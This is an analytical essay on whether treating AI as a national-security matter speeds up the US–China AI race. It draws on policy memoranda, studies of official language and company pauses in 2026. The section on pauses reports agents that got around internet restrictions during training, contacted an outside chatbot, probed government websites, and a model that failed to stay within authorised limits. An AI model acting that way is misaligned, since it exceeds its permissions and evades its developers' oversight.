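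The second promise is that fewer rules mean faster innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest reply, because a standard that creates demand for cleaner cars is quite different from one that makes a developer delay a model. American AI companies have also attracted enormous investment under comparatively light regulation, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that investors favor regulated markets.

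The third promise is that racing without rules makes a country safer. Abiri expects such a race to leave people more exposed to AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, then to put biological weapons within reach of more groups, and eventually to produce AGI that nobody can control. For example, a government that dropped screening rules for DNA orders to help its companies move faster would also help terrorists at home.

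His account fits American policy in 2025 better than in 2026. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters said the country would lose to China without it, though Congress never enacted the ban. A year later, officials used national security to justify new restrictions, including the June export control directive. Officials can therefore cite security to argue for less control if they mainly fear a rival and want to remove obstacles for their own companies, or for more control if they fear what a model can do.

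Officials who agree that there is a race may disagree about how to win it. Transformer describes two groups that both said they were beating China. The Biden administration restricted China's access to chips because it thought the first country to reach AGI might gain a permanent advantage. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close and defined victory as getting the world to use American technology, so they wanted to export more.

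### Rivalry and profit without the rhetoric

People who doubt that framing matters much can point out that the United States and China were rivals long before frontier models existed. If AI gives armies and spies an advantage, each government will want it. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian institute oiip, argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two countries, even if other states are in a different kind of competition. On this view, the incentives to compete would remain even if officials stopped using the word "race".

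Companies would also hurry without any help from governments. OpenAI would still be trying to beat Anthropic and Google if China had no AI industry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a corporate race alongside the military one, in which developers feel they must build and release AI quickly to survive. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for 2027, up from $1.8 billion for 2024, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

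This reply establishes that the framing did not create the race, but the framing could still make it worse. In the race model, two companies might dislike losing to each other without thinking that a competitor's success would be a catastrophe, while an official who sees the contest as one between freedom and tyranny may think it would be. Commercial rivals can also have a common regulator that can require the same precautions of all of them, whereas nobody can impose common precautions on the United States and China without an agreement.

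Commercial pressure and security language can also reinforce each other. A developer that wants to avoid a safety law can argue its case more easily if legislators already believe in a race with China. Legislators may find it easier to relax the law if they can call this a security policy instead of a favour to a company.

### Whether China is running the same race

The case for racing to AGI is weaker if China's government isn't trying to get there first. Transformer finds little sign of such an effort in China's public plans. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large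 state AGI project would require.

China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries can use at once. Some Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and think that AI must first learn to act in the physical world. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share offering, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

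Public plans are imperfect evidence. A government that wanted a secret lead would not announce it, and Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy enough chips. China also set itself the goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The article doesn't independently support Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of race talk, because its author is writing a paper with him. But the two countries' published plans do differ, and American officials who assume that China shares their goal could provoke China into starting the project they fear.

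An anecdote in the article suggests how this might happen. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

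### What three governments mean by "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts issued by the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They used a computer to record which terms appeared together within spans of fifteen terms. They then scored each pair from −1 to 1, with positive scores for terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict. They also measured which terms had the most connections to others.

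In the EU texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "health" (0.517), as it would be in rules for medical devices. In the American texts, it was linked to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), which are engineering qualities. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was linked to "stability" (0.242), "evaluation" and "rights". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for such different things that technical adjustments alone can't bring their policies together.

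The American result rests on very little text. "Safety" appears only 26 times, and the counts in the paper imply that "robustness" and "reliability" each appear just once, close to it. Leaving out one sentence might have changed the main American finding. The European connection with "health" is much firmer because "health" appears 83 times. The American texts also include President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office, so they partly describe a policy that no longer exists.

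Guo and Zhang also go too far when they say that the three governments are not competing over the same thing. Two states can regulate AI differently and still want the same chips, researchers and military advantages. The study measures how officials write about safety, and doesn't test whether they believe in a race. The study is more useful as a warning to negotiators. If American and Chinese officials agree in their new dialogue to share "safety" tests, the Americans may expect tests of whether a model works reliably, while the Chinese may also expect tests of whether its answers threaten social order.

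### The push for speed in 2026

The clearest official push for speed came in a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems they use "robust, steerable, controllable". MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* lists the deadlines. Within 90 days, officials had to plan how to give the agencies enough computing power, and the defence secretary had to update the rules on autonomous weapons. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies had to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly start using advanced models from several companies.

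Experts read the memorandum in opposite ways. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy laws. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it alongside the June order on testing and sees a government more cautious than it was in 2025, when it gave companies a relatively free hand. Both readings have some support in the text. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum also tells agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

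Agencies could adopt today's models in large numbers without anyone training a more powerful one, but government contracts give developers more money and another reason to compete. The memorandum followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how the company's models could be used. It lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims, so a company that sets such limits may now lose business to one that doesn't. This is close to the pressure in the race model.

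Trump's public remarks also favoured speed. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said this days after agreeing with Xi to start a dialogue on AI's dangers. Jay Clayton has spoken of the risk of not being first. These remarks are good evidence of how the administration sees the race, but they don't show that any company trained a model sooner than it otherwise would have.

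### Pauses and calls to slow down

Security concerns also slowed companies down in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it stopped most training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

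Companies also delayed releases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so OpenAI's pauses had not stopped it from producing a newer model.

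Most of these delays followed trouble with the companies' own models. They show that developers will sometimes slow down when they fear an accident, but not that treating AI as a national security matter makes them careful. The June export controls and the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 are better evidence for that, because officials intervened on security grounds. In both cases, they delayed customers' access to a finished model, but the developer could keep training the next one.

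Some people in the industry wanted a slowdown that covered everyone. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised OpenAI would match that commitment. *Pacing the Frontier* also called for a coordinated slowdown.

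The race model explains why Amodei wanted coordination. A leader that slows down alone gives up some of its lead, and a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could instead agree to take more precautions than competition would allow. But such an agreement would be hard to check, because evaluators in American companies can't report to Beijing on a secret US government project, or to Washington on a Chinese one.

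Amodei's record complicates the argument that security language leads to racing, because he has used the language of rivalry while also asking for restraint. Transformer notes that he has called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. In 2024 he favoured a group of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Aschenbrenner also combined rivalry with restraint, and Futerman's doubt that a government would ever slow down to use its lead for safety applies to Amodei's position too.

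### Separating the framing from everything else

The events of 2026 can't show how much the framing matters, because too much changed at once. In April, Mythos's hacking ability gave security agencies a reason to get involved, companies a valuable product to sell, and China a reason to catch up. If all three then moved faster, the security framing might have caused some of the acceleration, or the new capability might have caused both the framing and the acceleration. The agents' break-ins that summer gave developers a reason to slow down, and would have frightened them even if no official had called AI a security matter.

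Knowing when officials changed their language doesn't establish whether the national security framing speeds up the race. Officials who already plan to spend more on AI may start talking about a race to justify it, so the words can come first without being the cause. There is also no country to compare with the United States that has the same companies and the same rivalry with China, but a president who describes AI as a shared danger.

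Researchers could test part of the argument by giving several hundred officials the same test results, described to half as a sign that China is catching up and to the other half as a danger to both countries. They could then ask how much risk of losing control each official would accept to release a model six months sooner. A large difference between the groups would support the idea that framing raises enmity. However, officials answering a questionnaire wouldn't face the pressures of a real decision, such as satellite photographs of a rival or a company asking for permission to launch.
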